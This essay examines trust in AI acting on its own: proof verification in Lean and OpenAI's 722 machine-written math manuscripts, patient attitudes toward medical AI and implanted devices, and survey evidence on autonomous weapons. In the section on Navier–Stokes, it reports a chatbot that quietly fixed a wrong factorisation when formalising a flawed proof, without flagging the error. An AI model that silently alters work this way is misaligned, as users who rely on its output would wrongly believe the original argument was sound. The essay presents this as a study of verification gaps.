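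### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the proof of whatever statement it receives. It can't check that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

One way to get a statement wrong, which Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, count among the main types of mistranslation, is to change the order of "there is" and "for every". Take the extreme value theorem, a result from first-year calculus. A continuous function f on a closed interval, such as the temperature over one day, reaches a highest value somewhere. Written out carefully, the theorem asserts:

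*There is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x).*

Now suppose that whoever translates this into Lean swaps the first two phrases:

*For every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x).*

The second statement is also true, and the proof takes one line. Given any y, let x = y; then f(y) ≤ f(y). The kernel will correctly accept this proof, but the statement no longer implies that f has a highest value. It holds for every function, including f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no highest value because there is always a number a little closer to 1. Someone who saw only the label "extreme value theorem" and a report that Lean had verified the proof would wrongly believe that the AI had proved that theorem.

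Mistakes like this are common. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, has had 291 misstatements corrected so far, despite human review of every contribution. The maintainers also run AI provers on the collection, and when a prover settles an open problem, it is usually because somebody wrote the problem down wrongly (*Formal Conjectures* (2026)). Occasionally the original statement is at fault. Attempts to formalise one question by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that the published version had left out several necessary conditions.

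Software can catch some of these errors. Mohammad and Sheikh tested a method that compares what follows from the formal statement with what should follow from the original. On a test set they built themselves, it detected 89.6% of the misstatements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good translations. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3% of the misstatements.

A better protection is to have somebody else write the statement in advance. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a version already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes, so it could not tailor the statement to its proof. The theorem is therefore very likely true, but the paper could still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof and the written proof differ. In one lemma, the written proof claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a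 function, whereas the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different argument.

They give a toy example of how this can happen. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and also wrongly assumed that both factors were nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative at zero. When they asked the chatbot to translate this argument into Lean, it silently corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and returned a valid proof. A user who saw the valid proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

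Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why fluids can behave this way is relying on a written proof that no proof-checking software has verified.

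Lean can't assess whether a result matters. Its kernel accepts a correct proof that 1,234 + 1 = 1,235 just as it accepts a correct proof of a theorem that reorganises a whole subject. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expects judging importance to remain human work, according to The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

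### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs for fifty years. The first big argument concerned a question from 1852 about whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that they are. They showed, largely by hand, that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then worked through the arrangements for more than a thousand hours. For each one, it showed that one could shrink the map at that point, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original, so the original did not need a fifth colour.

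Many mathematicians disliked this proof because no human could read the computer's part. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant accepting something closer to an experiment than to a traditional proof. But the part written by hand caused at least as much trouble. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up checking it and found a simpler proof, which still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a fully formal version in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq.

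In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. That pyramid fills about 74% of the space. The proof, part of it by his student Samuel Ferguson, consisted of some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for four years. They were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the paper anyway in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof, which he and some twenty collaborators finished in 2014.

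Most mathematicians now accept both theorems. Growing used to computers may have helped, but the doubters also got an independent proof or a check of every step, as they could reasonably ask, after 29 years in one case and 16 in the other. In both cases people had chosen the problem, devised the argument and told the computer which cases to work through, so mathematicians were accepting machine calculation rather than machine initiative.

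### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the theory of computation, and a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

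About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures may not count the same thing, but by either, a large part of the release rests on written arguments that no proof assistant has checked.

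Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, and it revised fourteen more. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. A proof assistant's kernel catches this kind of error. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company would probably have lost little by doing so.

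Outside verification has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his own area of number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

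Opinions of the release differ. Michael Douglas of Harvard University considers the day of publication the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. These judgments are compatible, since a true and important theorem can be very badly written up.

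Other critics object to how OpenAI released the results. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, and not to use results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing used, but not the prompts or the model's name. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

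Later in October OpenAI made the opposite choice and drew criticism again. It announced a proof concerning another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private until a committee of five physicists was satisfied, so nobody else could check the proof in the meantime. Mathematicians who complain about both choices are consistent, because they want results that are public and checked, and each time they got only one of the two.

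### Referees, credit and young mathematicians

Even if all 719 remaining manuscripts are correct, experts still have to read them. If each took one expert a month, the total would be about sixty years of work for people who also teach. The list of abstracts alone runs to about forty pages. L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés* notes that checking would take many experts months even if all the proofs held up, and Tao warns that a shortage of proofs could give way to an overload. The Kepler referees spent four years on a single paper. A Lean proof relieves referees of checking the logic, but they still have to work out what the result means, whether it is new and how it fits with existing work.

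A trivial result can go unread without harm, but a claim to have solved a famous problem does some damage even if nobody reads the proof. Few people will spend three years on a question that OpenAI says it has answered, and if the answer later turns out to be wrong, much of that work will not have been done.

AI-produced proofs can also lead to disputes over credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Their own work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. A proof-checking kernel can't settle such a dispute, because a proof contains the same steps whether or not it was stolen. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship for an AI's proof would be dishonest, and accepts responsibility for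 the correctness of the proofs it publishes. That is a sensible rule about who wrote a proof, but it doesn't establish whose earlier ideas went into it.

Twenty-five leading mathematicians raised this problem of attribution in an open letter in September. They also argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians would break if none were willing to develop AI's ideas (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). More than 8,000 people have since signed the letter, so the worry is widespread, but the number of signatures doesn't show what share of mathematicians hold it.

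Doctoral students in mathematics typically learn the trade by solving an open problem that looks manageable in a few years. Three hours of computing may now solve it while the student is still halfway through. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, even though this is a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this weakness by grabbing as many of the rewards as it could. If he is right, young mathematicians who haven't yet earned any credit have the most to lose. There is no data on this yet, and students might instead use the same tools to attempt harder problems sooner. The open letter also acknowledges that AI could deepen mathematical study.

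Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count. The list would give referees some context for the 722 manuscripts and show students choosing a thesis topic which problems were still open after the AI had tried them.

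## Diagnosis, treatment and implanted devices

Few patients can check a diagnosis the way a mathematician can check an AI's proof, line by line, and most rely on a doctor to do it. Patients generally welcome AI that helps the doctor, but far fewer want AI that replaces the doctor. Yet hundreds of thousands of people live with an implanted defibrillator, which delivers electric shocks to the heart without a person approving each one.

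### From assisting a doctor to replacing one

In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 American adults about uses of AI in their own care. Sixty-five percent would want AI that scans their skin for signs of cancer, but only 40% would want a robot that could operate without a surgeon controlling it. Sixty percent would feel uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

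The 25-point gap looks like a reaction to autonomy, though a botched operation is also far worse than a false alarm about a mole. Autonomy explains less well why only 31% would want AI to guide their pain medication after surgery, since a doctor would still write the prescription. Pew described systems that aim to reduce addiction to pain medication and its abuse, partly by predicting which patients could benefit from treatment without opioids. Some respondents may have suspected that the AI was there to police them, and objected to that purpose more than to its autonomy.

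Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and published the results in 2025. About 58% viewed AI in health care favourably, but 73% preferred doctors to lead decisions even if the decisions were slightly less accurate. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, so the results can't be generalized to any country's population.

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about handing four roles to AI. People were most willing to hand over companionship, followed by mental health advice and teaching children, and least willing to hand over the role of doctor. In the British survey, by contrast, 86% saw a benefit in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, probably because that question concerned a tool rather than the doctor's whole job. Medicine can therefore rank near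 the top or at the bottom, depending on how much of the work people are asked to hand to AI.

*Who lets AI take over?* (2026) reports that women were less willing than men to hand over any of the four roles to AI, with the largest gaps in medicine and education. Countries also differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes, so an American poll is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

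People are reluctant to hand over tasks completely in fields other than medicine too. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, respondents chose complete automation in 10.4% of their answers about medicine and physical health and 11.1% of those about professional work. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform and their own contacts, so this isn't a national sample either.

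Patients may be less reluctant in a clinic than in a survey. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI system that gives a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In a later randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, researchers offered one group this kind of AI examination during a clinic visit and referred the other to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second.

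The trial shows that autonomy did not put these patients off, but they may not have preferred it, since the AI group didn't have to make another appointment. All the patients had also agreed to take part in a study. The clinic's staff started each examination, so the AI took no initiative.

### The fear of being an average case

One explanation for resistance to medical AI is "uniqueness neglect", patients' worry that a machine will treat them as average cases and miss what is different about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments testing this explanation. In the first, 40% of students offered a free stress assessment signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with just over a quarter when a computer would, although both groups had read the same accuracy figures. In the next experiments, people would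 pay less for automated care and were less swayed by a provider's better record when the provider was a machine.

Five further experiments tested the explanation. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more, and the worry about neglect statistically accounted for the preference for human care. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

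Removing the supposed cause and finding that resistance disappears gives better evidence than asking people for their reasons. But each change in these experiments also altered something else. "Personalised" care sounds like better care, a person choosing for a stranger has less at stake, and a doctor with the final say provides a second opinion and someone to hold responsible. The fear of being treated as an average case is probably one source of resistance, but the experiments can't show how much of it that fear explains.

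The resistance also has limits, which later citations tend to leave out. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out that people in these experiments preferred the human when the two providers were equally accurate, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it performed better. For example, a patient who treats an AI as five percentage points less accurate than it is would choose the doctor if both are right 85% of the time, but would choose the AI if its accuracy rises to 92%. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, that resistance is one consideration among several, such as cost and performance, and denied ever claiming that people always reject AI care.

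Another explanation is that patients find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly think they understand doctors. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found support for this across five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants rated how well they understood a medical decision, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for a doctor's decision than for an algorithm's. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it.

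Both explanations may be true, but they suggest different remedies. A patient who thinks the machine will overlook her unusual medical history needs evidence that it takes that history into account. A general description of how it recognises a tumour might even confirm her fear.

### Advice from chatbots

In two experiments published in 2024, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people medical advice of the kind that language models give. The advice was identical except for its label, which attributed it to a physician, an AI, or a physician with AI. People judged the advice less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI than when it mentioned only a physician.

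The result for the combined label doesn't match the earlier finding that a doctor's involvement removes the resistance. The earlier participants knew that a doctor would make the final decision, whereas "physician with AI" leaves open who decided. Some readers may have pictured a doctor copying a chatbot's answer.

People react differently to medical advice when they don't know its source. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart, and they rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors'. They also rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is a worse problem than aversion because following bad advice can harm a patient.

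In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people who placed more trust in professionals said that AI lacks consciousness and empathy, and that doctors have years of training and experience with real cases. AI's clear presentation and objective tone raised trust. Some respondents leaned towards AI or towards humans regardless of what the information said. The fear of being treated as an average case may matter less with a chatbot, since a patient can describe everything unusual about her illness and get an answer that mentions it, but this is a guess.

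### How much better than a doctor?

Expecting AI to benefit medicine is different from accepting its decisions. In Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza's *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 82.6% of the 1,026 Swedes surveyed expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. But the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that both physicians and the general public in Sweden want medical AI to be more accurate than humans and have only moderate trust in it.

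In spring 2025, the Gothenburg researchers sent their survey to 1,000 randomly selected people, half of them physicians, and asked how acceptable it was for an AI to miss things in various situations. Of the physicians, 45% completed it, but only 31% of the public sample did, or about 155 people, so the result for the public is fairly uncertain. Physicians know how doctors make diagnoses, so laypeople's illusions about doctors probably don't fully explain the stricter standard. Both groups would have a sensible reason for it if they were concerned that the same error could recur across many hospitals, like a fault in a fleet of cars.

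Patients also have to trust the organisation that chooses and runs the AI. Biały and colleagues suggest that trust in AI diagnosis may come partly from trust in the health system. In a national survey of 2,039 American adults in 2023, Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found that 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. People who knew more about AI were not noticeably more trusting.

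### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire to the heart. It measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart rate stays above the cardiologist's chosen limit for longer than a set time, the device tries to restore a normal rhythm. It often begins with a burst of rapid pacing, which the patient may hardly feel. If the pacing fails, it gives a strong shock, though the patient may be unconscious by then.

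Most implanted devices follow fixed rules that few people would call AI, so patients' views of them are evidence about trust in machines that act on their own initiative, not about trust in AI. These devices do intervene at the greatest depth, acting on a person's body without being asked. In a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, published in 2005, patients with an implanted defibrillator were 23% less likely to die over about four years than those given a placebo.

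In the same trial, patients with a defibrillator reported better psychological wellbeing than those on medical therapy alone after three months and after a year, but not after thirty months. Patients were assigned to treatment at random, so the difference can't come from keener patients choosing the device. Patients who had received a shock in the previous month reported a worse quality of life. Their illness may explain part of this, since sicker hearts set off more shocks, but the shocks themselves are painful and frightening.

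Some shocks are also mistakes, because the device can misclassify a harmless fast rhythm as a deadly one. A trial with 1,500 patients, published in 2012, tested whether defibrillators should intervene less. Under conventional settings, the device responded within seconds to a heart rate of 170 beats a minute. In another group, it responded only at 200 beats a minute or more. Patients in that group were almost 80% less likely to receive a first inappropriate treatment than those with conventional settings, and about half as likely to die during an average follow-up of 1.4 years. Few patients died in any group, so the estimated effect on deaths is imprecise, but patients were clearly better off with a device that acted less often.

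### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can make them lose consciousness. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates the sugar level about every five minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump gives more or less insulin accordingly. Most users still have to tell the system when they eat, but between meals it adjusts the insulin on its own, day and night.

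In a six-month trial with 168 people, published in 2019, users of an automated insulin system increased the time their blood sugar spent in the target range from 61% to 71% of the day, while the figure stayed at 59% for people who had a sensor and a pump without the automation. Every participant completed the trial, which suggests they found the system tolerable, though people who dislike the idea of such a pump were unlikely to volunteer.

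Automated insulin systems can do worse in everyday use. Laurel Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who started on an early commercial system, and 30% stopped using the automation within six months. Their main reasons were trouble calibrating the sensor, too many alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. Like drivers who switch off lane-keeping systems that beep too often, they objected to the work the system made for them rather than to insulin doses that nobody had requested.

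Some people with diabetes wanted automated insulin delivery before any company sold it. In the mid-2010s, they and their families wrote their own control programs, connected them to existing pumps and shared the instructions online. They were unusually determined and technically skilled, but their efforts show that patients can want a machine to act on their bodies without approval for each action.

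### Consent, narrow scope and supervision

Most patients in Busch's survey wanted doctors to lead decisions, yet no doctor approves the individual shocks or insulin adjustments that devices deliver. Three features of these devices may help explain why patients tolerate this.

Before implanting a defibrillator, a doctor explains what it does, and the patient can refuse it. By agreeing, she authorises every later shock in advance, whereas a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has never agreed to what the car does. Discussing her risk of sudden death also helps the patient understand what the shocks are for, though she may not welcome each one.

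The authorisation is also narrow. A defibrillator can treat a dangerous heart rhythm, but it can't change the patient's medication or decide that she needs surgery. An "AI doctor" has no such limit, so a person who agrees to one has to trust its judgment on matters she can't foresee. A device with a narrow task can still make a fatal mistake, such as delivering too much insulin.

A cardiologist supervises the device before and after it acts, by setting its limits, reading the record of what it has done and changing the settings if it has intervened wrongly. Having a doctor check each decision would take too long when the heart has stopped pumping blood. There is usually time for such a check in diagnosis, and NYU Stern's account of the 2019 experiments quotes Bonezzi advising that physicians "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. Endorsement could raise trust even if the physician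 barely looked at the case, so a hospital that relies on it should make sure that physicians have time to review each case.

Implanted devices combine prior consent, a narrow task and a supervising doctor, so it's hard to say how much each contributes to trust in them. Patients with a failing heart may also accept a defibrillator simply because the alternative is a higher risk of death. An experiment could describe the same device to different people, vary which of the three conditions apply, and compare their reactions. It would have to include people who would refuse the implant, since studies of existing users leave them out.

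Patients may also stop wanting a treatment they once consented to. Someone who accepts a defibrillator at sixty to avoid sudden death may not want its shocks while dying of cancer at eighty. A clinician can switch the shocks off without surgery if the patient asks. Nathan Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last days of life, and eight patients had received a shock in the minutes before they died.

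## Autonomous weapons and cyber defence

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. It is meant to harm the people it attacks, and unlike a patient with a defibrillator, they have not agreed to let a machine act on their bodies. Cyber defence software can be just as independent, for example when it detects an intruder in a network and cuts the connection. In both cases, the person who activates the system authorises it in advance to initiate each shot or block itself. If people accept the software but reject the weapon, they must be reacting to something other than independence, probably the system's perceived purpose.

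### Support for four technologies

In *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues compared public support for four autonomous technologies. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly supportive), with a midpoint of 2.5.

| Autonomous technology | 2018 | 2020 |
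| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Weapons came last in both years, 0.37 points behind cyber defence in 2018 and 0.33 behind in 2020. Autonomy can't easily explain this gap, because the researchers described both technologies as needing no human input after activation. Respondents read about "military technology" that could "target and fire weapons", whereas the description of cyber defence mentioned neither armed forces nor harm to people. The researchers didn't say what the weapon was for, so it could have been defensive. The gap may therefore reflect the harm a weapon does, or who owns it, as much as its purpose.

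Respondents were worried about harm, especially from autonomous weapons. In 2020 they averaged 1.59 for the danger of autonomous weapons to civilians and 1.96 for the safety of cyber defence, on a four-point scale where a lower score means more concern. Support for cyber defence fell by 0.21 points between 2018 and 2020 despite its defensive purpose, and support for autonomous weapons fell by 0.17.

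The researchers also asked how likely people would be to support using autonomous weapons for a mission "of high importance to US national security". The average in 2020 was 2.31, compared with 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general. With vehicles and surgery, by contrast, people were less willing to ride in the car or have the operation than to support the technology. An important purpose seems to make autonomous weapons more acceptable. However, the same people answered both questions, the answer options differed, and supporting the mission did not put respondents at physical risk.

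### Familiarity and delegation

People more familiar with AI were more supportive of most of these technologies. Horowitz and colleagues scored familiarity from 0 to 5 in the 2020 survey. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with about 0.09 points more support for autonomous vehicles, 0.10 for surgery and 0.06 for cyber defence, but not with greater support for weapons.

Support was more closely linked to using AI than to knowing about it. It was generally higher among people who used AI at home or work, or who let it pick their music and films. Knowledge of AI may even be linked to lower support for autonomous weapons. The regression table in the article's appendix shows less support for them among people who did better on two questions about AI, although the article itself reports no such link.

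The researchers also expected people to be more willing to hand a task to a machine if they already handed it to another person. Of the 564 respondents who had never used a ride-hailing app such as Uber before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. This fits the expectation, but using ride-hailing is probably, at least in part, a sign of openness to new technology, because people who used it were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, and ride-hailing doesn't accustom people to delegating the use of force.

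Two other comparisons give the delegation theory little support. Almost everyone leaves surgery to a surgeon, yet autonomous surgery was no more popular than autonomous vehicles. The 123 people without a driving licence, who must already rely on others to drive, averaged 2.52 for autonomous vehicles, compared with 2.37 for licence holders, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Support without trust

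*Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 1,008 Americans, with quotas to match the population. Respondents saw short descriptions of AI systems that varied randomly in field, degree of autonomy, accuracy and regulator. The five fields were self-driving cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. After each description, respondents rated separately whether they supported the use of AI and whether they trusted it.

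Support exceeded trust in every field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones, 0.050 for cars, 0.047 for surgery and 0.045 for social media moderation. The researchers call people's willingness to support technologies they don't trust a "trust paradox".

The gap between support and trust is a twentieth of the scale, so "paradox" is a strong word for it. The gap was also about as large when a human had full control (0.052) as when the machine did (0.049), so it isn't specific to machines that act by themselves. People may be more reluctant to say that they trust something than that they support it. Someone can reasonably distrust an armed drone and still support its use because she expects commanders to watch it closely, or because she thinks the alternative is worse.

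Still, the two measures aren't interchangeable. A poll that measures only trust will somewhat underestimate support, and where opinion is evenly divided, that could make a majority look like a minority. The choice matters less for comparing fields or designs, since trust and support moved together in this experiment. Raising the system's accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points and trust by 0.37 on a five-point scale. Replacing full human control with full autonomy had about a third as large an effect, lowering support by 0.13 and trust by 0.12.

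Support for armed drones was no lower than for self-driving cars, which doesn't fit the low support for weapons in *Adopting AI*. The word "drone" may be the reason, because it probably makes people think of a remotely piloted aircraft, and in a third of the descriptions a human did have full control.

Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people support AI they distrust. They considered five beliefs, including a fear of missing out and a hope that later versions will be safer. But they analysed these beliefs mainly for the least popular use, AI that replaces human judgment in social media moderation. Their analysis helps explain why people disliked that use and gives little insight into why anyone would support a weapon they don't trust.

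### Polls and experiments on "killer robots"

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters give no reason for using them. Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reported that a majority of Americans opposed them. Soldiers, veterans and military families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) adds that people who were "not sure" leaned towards precaution. In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries and found that 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, commissioned the poll.

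These numbers had legal significance because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war dating from 1899, appeals to the public conscience. Campaigners argued that public revulsion would therefore make autonomous weapons unlawful.

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) used survey experiments to test how firm the opposition was. Opposition weakened when the weapon had an advantage over the alternatives, such as protecting American soldiers, and when other countries or armed groups were also developing such weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz calls Carpenter's earlier survey "path-breaking". Carpenter's findings and Horowitz's can both be true, since people may oppose a weapon in general and still make exceptions.

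It is less clear that purpose caused the exceptions. A weapon that protects soldiers has a sympathetic purpose, but it also leads to fewer deaths than the alternative, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths would respond in the same way as someone who cares about what the weapon is for. The scenarios also gave people reasons to approve. A scenario in which the weapon mistook a wedding for a military convoy would have been just as realistic, and would presumably have increased opposition. Active-duty troops were also the most opposed in Carpenter's survey, which would be odd if protecting soldiers were a decisive argument.

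Some people who oppose AI weapons support them if adversaries are developing them too. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. In a 2018 survey that Horowitz and colleagues cite, 30% of Americans supported developing AI for warfare. Support rose to 45%, still less than half, if adversaries were developing similar weapons.

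### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It uses an Ipsos survey of 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), so the midpoint is 4. The table gives the average ratings for four of the six uses.

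| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Suggesting attack options during combat | Defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.71 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.91 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.98 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
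| France | 5.39 | 5.06 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.21 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.52 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous defence system was the least accepted use in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The higher averages elsewhere don't establish majority support, because an average of 4.3 can come from a split population. The averages are probably also somewhat too favourable, because across the nine countries people who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle. In France, 28.5% of respondents felt unable to judge any of the six.

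Respondents also rated their agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. National averages ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Anyone who took "never" literally should have given the autonomous defence system a 1, yet the German average for it was 4.15. People seem to agree with the principle but make exceptions for a particular system, especially one that defends against "enemy units". A pollster could therefore report overwhelming opposition or cautious acceptance among the same respondents, depending on which question was used.

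The two surveys that found 61% opposition in 2018 and milder results in 2026 asked different questions in different sets of countries, so they don't show that opinion has softened. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may still have changed some minds in between.

People's general views of AI predicted their support for military AI better than their views of lethal autonomous weapons did. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more favourable to its military uses, and those more willing to use military force were also more favourable. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to average support across the six uses, but people who held this view rated the autonomous defence system lower. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country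 to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will. They surveyed people only once, so they can't test this explanation.

### Purpose, harm and time to decide

In all nine countries, people found it more appropriate for AI to suggest attacks than for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units by itself, by margins from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. They also preferred the drones that disrupt enemy communications, which are a means of attack but don't kill anyone directly, to the defence system. So a defensive purpose matters less than whether the machine kills without a human decision. It is harder to say how much of the reaction is due to the killing and how much to the missing human, because the defence system was the only use that the researchers explicitly described as working without human intervention.

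These surveys also did not specify how fast the system had to respond or whether a person would have had time to decide. Defence often leaves less time than attack, so some people who seem to approve of defensive use may only be accepting that nobody could step in. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying low over the sea may leave a ship's crew about a minute to react, whereas officers can spend days planning an air strike.

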